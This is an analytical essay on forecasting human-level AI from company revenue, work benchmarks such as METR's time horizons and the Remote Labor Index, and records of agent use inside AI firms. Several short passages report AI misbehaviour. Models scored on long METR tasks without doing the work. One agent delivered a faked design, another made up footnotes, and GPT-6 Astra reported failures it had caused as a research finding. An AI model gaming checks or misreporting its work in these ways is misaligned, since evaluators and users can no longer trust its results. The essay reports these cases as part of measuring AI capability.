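Even a company's total revenue depends on how it does its accounts. In September 2026, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained in October that it was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports the same correction, citing a person familiar with the matter.

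The difference concerns sales through cloud companies, which offer AI models to their own customers and keep part of the price. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic can use gross accounting, recording all $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, which means it records only its own share. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to give investors a number comparable to Anthropic's.

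This hardly matters for a forecast that runs for years, because raising revenue by 40% brings the target less than four months closer if sales triple every year. But it can ruin an estimate of growth. The figures for OpenAI were a little over $40 billion in August, $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October, which looks like a surge followed by a collapse, but most of the movement came from a change of method. The combined figure of $105 billion also mixes Anthropic's gross sales with OpenAI's net sales, as You and Bye acknowledge.

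Run rates have their own problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that a company can base one on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI would not tell *Fortune* how it calculates its own. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. A growing company's run rate is also much higher than its actual revenue over the past year. If sales triple smoothly over a year and end at a run rate of $50 billion, revenue for that year is only about $30 billion.

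Falling prices further weaken the link between revenue and capability. If the price of a task drops by two-thirds and customers order three times as many, AI does three times the work for the same revenue. Low prices also undermine the idea that revenue has a natural end point. Suppose the world's office workers earn $30 trillion a year and AI becomes able to do everything they do. If AI charges what they earned, its revenue will be $30 trillion. If competition drives the price down to a sixth of that, its revenue will be $5 trillion, and a forecaster waiting for $100 trillion will not recognize that AI can already do all office work. If revenue triples every year from August 2026, it will reach $5 trillion in 3.5 years and $100 trillion in 6.2 years.

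Customers also get value that they don't pay for. A programmer might pay $2,400 a year for a coding agent that saves her 200 hours of work worth $100 an hour. If next year's model saves her 400 hours at the same price, her benefit doubles from $20,000 to $40,000, but the seller's revenue doesn't change. People who use free chatbots add even less to revenue. The physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved for $116 are an extreme case of value exceeding revenue.

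AI companies' own use of their models brings in no revenue. The Tencent reporter 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, summarises a letter to investors from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund. According to this summary, about 15% of Anthropic's computing power went to internal use of Claude in September. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents were working about eight days for every day a person worked, compared with 0.7 days in May 2025.

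A developer can keep its strongest model off the market, perhaps because it fears misuse, can't yet control the model, or wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Its revenue then reflects only the weaker models it sells. That revenue may level off as those models stop attracting new customers, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that AI progress has stopped. When the company releases the better model, revenue may jump in a way that no one could have predicted from the earlier trend.

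An AI company's sales may stay flat while it makes its fastest progress, because it can use its AI internally instead of selling it. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If the total doubles and the customers' share falls to 30%, the company still has 60 units for customers, but it now has 140 for research, three and a half times as many as before. Extrapolating revenue is therefore likely to give too late a date for human-level AI if companies come to value their models more as researchers than as products.

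### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue reportedly stayed roughly flat in autumn 2026 while AI was improving quickly. Forlini, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources, writes that the company ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected.

The formula would have given different answers at the beginning and end of those two months. Landymore reports that revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. Four such quarters multiply revenue by five, and at that pace a company with $50 billion reaches $100 trillion in 4.7 years. By the end of November the latest growth factor was 1, and the formula gives no date because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

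AI was still improving, as METR's estimate for October and the Riemann proof in November show. Both concern Anthropic's models, which helps explain what happened to OpenAI. A customer choosing a coding agent compares it with the others on sale that month, so a company can improve its model and still lose business to a rival that improves its own more.

The reported causes fit this explanation. Forlini says the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, was at least partly to blame. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by how well OpenAI's product operates a computer. Google's new Neon model was also gaining customers. Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending, according to insiders. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers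 had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended in September, so the doubling doesn't contradict a flat October and November.

The trend is steadier when the two companies are combined. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), also reporting on Aschenbrenner's letter, puts Anthropic's run rate at $81 billion in October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to $131 billion, about a quarter more than in August. If that increase took two to two and a half months, revenue was still growing roughly three- to fourfold a year. This is slower than the 7.5x that You and Bye calculated for the first part of 2026, but they had already noticed signs of a slowdown that year. The two companies took about three months to nearly double their revenue at the start of 2026, and then around four months to double it again.

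If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for a year while Anthropic's tripled, their combined revenue would still grow 2.2-fold. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to two bad months at one company, and more to a slowdown at all the leading companies at once. Even a shared slowdown would not prove that capability had stalled, since prices might have fallen or the companies might be keeping more computing power for their own use.

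### A trillion dollars by the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner expects growth to speed up again. His investor letter, dated 24 November, is more than 160 pages long, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). In it, he reports that his fund, Situational Awareness, lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (The Economist, 2026) presents the letter as an example of how much Silicon Valley and Wall Street disagree about AI.

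According to 凤凰网, the letter predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will have a combined run rate above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. 晓静's account applies the figure to the leading AI labs in general, which would make it a little easier to reach. Investors generally expect much less. Their estimates for Anthropic at that date are $120 billion to $200 billion, about 1.5 to 2.5 times its revenue in October.

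The forecast requires faster growth than the companies managed in 2025, but slower growth than in the first part of 2026. Starting from $131 billion in October and allowing 14 months:

| Yearly growth | Combined run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 3x | $470 billion |
| 4.7x, as in 2025 | $800 billion |
| 7.5x, as in early 2026 | $1.4 trillion |

Aschenbrenner describes two ways customers might come to spend so much. AI could take $1 trillion, or about 3%, of the world's white-collar pay, which he puts at about $30 trillion. Or 50,000 businesses could each spend $20 million a year on Claude, as they might if it did the work of expensive researchers. These sums show that enough money exists, but not that customers will spend it on AI within 14 months. Many of them would have to reorganise their work first.

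Besides past revenue, Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on how fast he thinks AI will improve, from which he works out what companies could charge for it. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. His model, which he calls naive, then gives combined revenue of $6.3 trillion if AI progress runs at three times its normal speed, or about $2 trillion after allowing for slow adoption by businesses. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind the automation dates rather than fitting it to data. His trillion-dollar forecast therefore depends on his belief in rapid AI progress, and citing it as separate evidence for that belief would count the same judgement twice. He also has money at stake, since Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding.

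The prediction has the advantage that it can be checked soon. Even if the two companies' revenue keeps tripling and reaches $470 billion at the end of 2027, which would be remarkable growth at that size, Aschenbrenner's figure will have been more than double the actual one.

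## Tests on samples of paid work

Revenue depends on prices, accounting and competition as well as on what AI can do. Researchers can avoid most of these other influences by giving AI a sample of paid work and grading the results. Christiano thought trends in real jobs would be easier to extrapolate than impressions from a chat, and these tests are the closest researchers have come to collecting such data under controlled conditions.

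### Grading finished work

In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experts compare an AI's work on each task with a professional's without knowing which is which, so an AI that wins half the time is as good as the professionals. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) note in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* that AI won more than half of the comparisons in some occupations in the first results.

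Within months, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval as a whole, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). AI had reached the test's clear end point, yet its effects on the economy were still muted in February 2026. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, thinks benchmarks in general have this problem, because tasks that researchers can grade quickly are cleaner than real work.

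Kan and colleagues object instead that GDPval's designers chose fields by their share of GDP, although AI matters far more in some fields than in others. Their rival test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on six projects (2.5%). Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 passed on 38 (15.8%).

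Most of the other 202 projects still fell short of professional quality. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional up close. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture it had made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model that did not match the picture.

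Fakes like this make the index expensive to run because people have to inspect the files. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. But it passed far too many projects by newer models, such as 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when human judges passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track which model is ahead, but a forecaster who used its scores would have seen a jump that was mostly due to the judge's errors.

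Even the human scores aren't directly comparable, because the Center for AI Safety gave the newest models a stronger set-up, with a desktop of more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticises each draft. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other models $50. Some of the rise from 2.5% may therefore come from the set-up.

A forecaster who ignores this still has to decide the trend's shape. Suppose the rise took eight months, and the forecaster wants to predict when AI will succeed on 90% of the projects.

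| What stays constant | Time from 15.8% to 90% |
|---|---|
| The score multiplies by the same factor each month | 7.5 months |
| The odds of success multiply by the same factor each month | 16 months |
| The score gains the same number of points each month | 45 months |

Constant growth in the odds is the most natural assumption for a percentage because it keeps the score below 100%. But two scores are too few to tell which of the three assumptions is right, and the assumptions give dates that are three years apart.

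Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

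Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had handed it in. The models Hong tested in November also failed, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

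Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun to hand it over to the model. Dropping such tasks makes sense in a test of what AI can't yet do, but it holds down the scores. If Epoch replaced every task that AI mastered with a harder one, the average could stay at 65% while AI took over most office work. Forecasts based on the results should therefore also count the tasks that Epoch has dropped.

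### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a measure without a ceiling. A percentage stops at 100, but researchers can always look for a longer task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out how METR calculated it in the original study:

1. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. Some take a moment and others about eight hours.
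2. It ran each model on the tasks and recorded whether it succeeded.
3. For each model, it fitted a curve to the chance of success, *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time. The same curve also gives the length for 80%.
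5. It plotted the logarithm of *h* against the model's release date and drew a straight line through the points. The slope gives the time that horizons take to double.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.83, which means GPT-5 should succeed on 87% of tasks that take a person 14 minutes and 13% of those that take 23 hours. The 50% horizon is about five times as long as the 80% horizon, but the two have grown at similar rates across models, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the doubling time.

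That rate has not been constant. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives 129 days for the period since 2023. METR's 20 November update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

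The table shows how long it would take to get from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours), which is about 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the original estimate | 3.3x | 3.3 years |
| 129 days, since 2023 | 7.1x | 2.0 years |
| 3.6 months, the latest estimate | 10x | 1.7 years |

The acceleration could have come from the choice of coding tasks, because AI companies work especially hard on coding. But *METR Time Horizons*, a post from March 2026, points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many other subjects, also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

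### When models outrun the tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and by early 2026 it was running out of long ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower, a difference equal to about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 129 days.

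The interval is so wide because luck on a couple of the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a test's 12 longest tasks each take 16 hours. If a model solves seven of them, a curve as steep as GPT-5's puts its horizon at about 24 hours. If it solves nine, the same curve puts it at 60 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses, since few people will spend a week on a test. Answers to these tasks are also harder to check. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate because the model had found a way to score without doing the work. If such cheating becomes more common as models improve, it will make the trend look too steep.

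METR has tried to keep up by adding tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of these estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so the change did not break the trend. But the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger set as nearly saturated too, and several later models had no published horizon by October. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes still longer tasks and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

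The most recent part of the trend, which matters most to a forecaster, is therefore the least certain. There is little doubt that horizons are growing. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 hours, it was more than twice as long as GPT-5's the summer before. An error of that size matters more for deciding whether the doubling time is three months or five.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's steep curves suggest that AI takes over work abruptly. A task slightly beyond a model's horizon may be well within its successor's, so workers could see AI go from failing at their work to doing it within a year or two. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues call this a crashing wave and find little sign of it in ordinary work. They describe a rising tide instead, in which AI gets better at short and long tasks at the same time.

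They took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They selected over 6,600 that involve text and on which AI would, by GPT-4's estimate, save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and gave every example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, according to what a manager would think of them. A score of 7 means the work is just good enough for the manager to use without changes.

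Across all models and tasks, 60% of the results scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at just under 50%. Installation and repair had the highest, at 69%, though this covers only the parts of that work that involve text. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

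Task length made surprisingly little difference. When tasks were ten times as long, success fell by about 6.6 percentage points. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's success falls from 50% to 13% over the same tenfold increase. Both studies fit their curves in log-odds. On that scale, the drop is 0.27 for the office work and about 1.9 for GPT-5, so METR's curve is seven times as steep.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task on which AI reaches a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimate. But their curve of success rate against task length is so flat that a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task AI can do at a given success rate. The table shows how AI's success rate would change on a task where it now succeeds 10% of the time, if both trends continue and the slopes stay the same.

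| Years from now | METR's tasks (129-day doubling) | Office tasks (2.7-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 14% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 25% |

These figures imply that, among tasks AI is still bad at, AI is taking over software work faster than office work. A forecaster who compared only the doubling times would conclude the opposite.

The kind of work probably explains much of the difference in slope. A long programming task often fails if any one step goes wrong, but a long office task may consist of independent parts, such as ten separate letters, and a manager may accept all ten if each is passable. Mertens and colleagues similarly interpret the slope as reflecting how many steps in a row have to go right.

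Errors in the time estimates may also have flattened the curve. The raters estimated how long each task takes, and people often misjudge this. If some tasks labelled as ten hours really take two, and some labelled as one hour take five, the two groups become more alike and the difference in success between them shrinks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Remote Labor Index uses times from the professionals who did the projects, and success there doesn't fall with length at all. Current models can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

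However, a flat curve does not prove that workers will have plenty of warning. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each length, and an AI always succeeds on 60 of them and always fails on the other 40. The curve is flat at 60%. If the next model succeeds on those 60 and ten more, the average rises by only ten points, but for people who do one of the ten new tasks, AI has gone from always failing to always succeeding in a single release. The average still helps economists measure how fast automation is spreading, but it is much less informative about any one job.

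If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to do 88% to 97% of these tasks at a barely sufficient standard by 2030, and 78% to 91% of them better than an average worker. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Starting from 30% in late 2025, two halvings would bring it to 7.5% around 2030, which is a success rate of 92.5%, in the middle of their first range. They call this forecast an upper bound because it assumes that progress won't slow down. But their data end in 2025, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has since doubled in speed, so it's hard to treat any rate from that period as a maximum.

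### An exponential or an S-curve

Ge and colleagues question whether METR's data show exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve directly to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The S-curve fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. They estimated that growth stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025 and that horizons might soon level off.

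The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks, because the two fits weigh errors differently. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% error counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, where a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 14,400 times as much as one on a one-minute horizon, so their score depends almost entirely on the last few models. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it with their own.

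Results from later models contradict the simple version of their argument. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height when growth stops speeding up. GPT-5 came out two months after their date for that point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if it lay near the curve, horizons should not have risen much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 40. METR's new tasks may account for some of the difference, but not for a horizon nine times the predicted maximum.

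Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of two abilities. One comes from basic training and the other from learning to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve, and because the two are multiplied, a new ability can keep the horizon growing after an old one has levelled off. In their fit, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024 and reasoning was due to grow fastest in June 2026. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown after that date. Supporters of the model could reply that a further breakthrough has started a third curve, and nobody could refute this from the horizons alone.

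Their more general point still holds, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the final height the trend has already covered. If horizons were going to level off at 2,000 hours, a model at 40 hours would be 2% of the way up, and the growth rate would have fallen by 2%, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to a little under 3.7. METR could not detect that change with confidence intervals as wide as Opus 4.6's.

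To predict a slowdown, forecasters would have to look at what produces the growth. One example is the computing power used to train models, which has doubled about every six months, according to Windows on Theory.

### Whether these trends are cleaner

Unlike impressions of how smart a model seems, work tests give forecasters a unit of measurement, but each test uses a different one, and the results can be hard to reconcile. Claude Opus 4.6 probably beat professionals on GDPval, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, and succeeded on 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A fourth test, Agents' Last Exam, has over 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports that every AI agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the exam's hardest level.

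Part of the disagreement comes from what the graders count. Somerstep and colleagues gave the model Kimi-k2.5 simulated office work that required operating various programs. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps but got only about 60% of the individual operations right, so an employer might consider it either promising or unusable as an assistant.

METR has the most regular record, with models going back to 2019, although the doubling time has shortened. Mertens and colleagues have more than a year of data on a far wider range of work. The Remote Labor Index has a less regular record because its set-up changed, and Epoch's test is too new to have a trend. Christiano was right that such data would be easier to extrapolate than impressions of a chat, but so far mainly for well-defined tasks, especially software.

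No one has found a score on any of these tests that corresponds to human-level AI. GDPval seemed to have such a score, but AI passed it without becoming able to take over the jobs the tasks came from. According to Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham wrote in a February report for Epoch AI that they expect progress on such tests to go along with economic usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

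Windows on Theory tries to estimate the share of an industry's tasks that AI can do from its time horizon, by assuming that tasks twice as long are half as common. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do, so four doublings take AI from being able to do half of an industry's tasks to 97%. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over 14 months. The essay calls the assumption "not really justified". The estimate also depends on long tasks being harder for AI than short ones, which is not the case for the freelance projects.

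Real work may also be harder than test tasks of the same length. Windows on Theory suggests that this "messiness tax" divides the horizon by some fixed number. If so, the horizon grows at the same rate but reaches any given length later. Dividing it by ten causes a delay of 3.3 doublings, or one year at the latest rate. Ho mentions a larger gap for tasks where AI has to work from what it sees on a screen. Horizons on these tasks have been 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. At about two doublings a year, the rate he gives for such tasks, AI would need another two and a half to three and a half years to reach the same horizon on them. But if the gap widens as jobs get longer, for example because a year-long project involves more colleagues and more changes of plan, the delay will grow too.

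In February, Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. He used METR's trend to forecast the first, rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, and put even odds on success by late 2027. The second was writing an article. He found no clear trend to extend, so he relied on what he called "vibes-based forecasting" and estimated late 2028 or early 2029. The third was copying a finished article into two publishing systems, which takes him about two hours. One agent copied the text but made up the footnotes, and Ho put even odds on success by mid-2028.

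Ho did not conclude that he would lose his job in 2029, because when AI takes over one part of a job, people spend more time on the rest and may discover parts that nobody had thought of testing. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff did, the staff would still have to follow the guest's answers and think of good questions on the spot. He thinks work can keep shifting in this way for a surprisingly long time, so forecasters who estimate when a job will be automated from the tasks that seem to make it up today will usually pick too early a date.

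## What usage, output and employment records show

Forecasters can use workplace records to check whether AI's steep progress on tests carries over into ordinary work. These records cover whatever tasks people gave AI and what came of them, rather than tasks researchers chose in advance.

### An early attempt to track automation job by job

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for signs of an automation revolution in American workplaces three years before ChatGPT. That October, a presidential debate moderator had cited a study saying that automation could eliminate a quarter of American jobs within ten years. Their reasoning, given in *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, was that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so if a wave of automation was coming, the records of the previous twenty years should show its beginning.

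Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019 to find what best predicted the ratings. Twenty-five job features from O*NET explained about 55% of the variation, compared with about 15% for pay, employment and two existing scores of how vulnerable jobs were to automation. These features fit traditional kinds of automation, and the same ones remained the best predictors throughout, whereas a new kind of automation should have changed which features mattered. Increases in automation predicted no change in pay or employment, so Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers had little to fear even if an automation revolution came.

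An article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also found little sign that job losses were speeding up in the occupations that writers on automation most often use as examples.

These findings may well be right about the years they cover, but they did not indicate the changes that followed. The ratings described machines that employers had already installed, and no employer had a useful language model in 2019. There was an earlier trend, but only in AI laboratories, where GPT-2 had just appeared. The data were also sparse, with fewer than two reports per job in twenty years.

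The meaning of the ratings may also have changed. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reports no net change in the level of automation, but says that changes in how people use words may be hiding one. For example, a secretary with a word processor might have called her job highly automated in 1999, while her successor in 2019, with far better software, might have called it only moderately automated. Chatbot Arena's voters similarly became stricter about AI's answers.

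### What people use AI for

AI companies can immediately see what people ask for. Anthropic's Economic Index, last updated in June 2026, sorts use of Claude by occupation and by whether people collaborate with Claude or delegate the work to it.

Anthropic's index uses private conversations, so Somerstep and colleagues built an open version from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They matched about 790,000 work-related English conversations to O*NET's list of tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations (about four of the nearly 900 in O*NET) showed AI use for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% (about 36) in Anthropic's 2025 index.

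This tenfold difference probably comes mostly from the data. The public collection is smaller, which forced Somerstep and colleagues to lower the number of conversations needed for a task to count, and some of it dates from the time of GPT-3.5. A forecaster who put the two figures on one chart would see a trend that doesn't exist. Even within one index, a task counts once enough conversations match it, whether one bookkeeper in a hundred or nearly all of them use AI for it.

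People also bring AI the work it is already good at. Anthropic reported in June that 93% of conversations with Claude had a useful outcome, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026). Yet Claude Fable 5 succeeded on only 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both figures can be right, because few people keep asking AI for things it has failed to do.

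EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern among scientists. Data analysis made up 34% of the Claude sessions Anthropic examined and 48% of those with its coding agent, but only an estimated 28% of researchers' time. The scientists considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

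The share of work that people delegate outright would be the most useful part of a usage index for forecasting human-level AI. But that share can change even if the model's ability doesn't. For example, delegation may jump the week a company adds a "do it for me" button to its chatbot.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Some AI companies now publish how often agents succeed at tasks set by their own staff. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

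OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded, and excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

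*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. METR, by contrast, estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. The two companies may really differ that much.

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and compared them with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His other figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

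METR's results suggest that Naam's conversion is reasonable. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra, which has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is between seven and eight hours, or 35 to 40 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

OpenAI's published success rates also provide a rough check on the internal horizons. The table shows the result of fitting METR's success curve to the rates for the two task lengths, taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

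| Success rate without help | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown, which agrees with his finding that internal horizons grew far more slowly than one would predict from the benchmarks. But the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. The 80% estimate is also much less certain, because it extrapolates from data on tasks of several hours to tasks of a quarter of an hour. At 50%, METR's horizon is 18 times as long as OpenAI's, and Naam's choice of an 80% success rate nearly doubles that ratio.

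The comparison is unfair to AI in several ways. One is that METR leaves a model alone until it finishes, while a researcher at OpenAI may step in as soon as something looks wrong. Suppose agents finish 35 of 100 tasks alone and another 36 after some help. If half of those 36 would have succeeded without the help, the unaided success rate is 53%, not 35%.

Researchers also ask for things that nobody could do, because the idea is mistaken or the data don't exist. This is one of the objections Naam answers. Impossible requests matter most at high success rates. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

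OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently. An engineer who knows a system might fix a problem in 20 minutes that would take a skilled newcomer three hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff and METR's to newcomers, that task would count as nine times as long in METR's test.

METR's labels contain errors too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the 33-fold gap between 14-fold and 76-fold. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

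Some of the gap between models' performance on tests and at work is surely real, because workplaces are messier than tests and many research tasks can't be checked automatically. METR's November update included more open-ended tasks for this reason. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

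Like the "messiness tax", a constant 33-fold gap would only push a forecast back, by about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam believes the gap is widening, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit agents.

### Code that waits for a reviewer

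Even when AI succeeds at a task, the company may not produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. But the firm set its target as a number of submissions, which developers can meet partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

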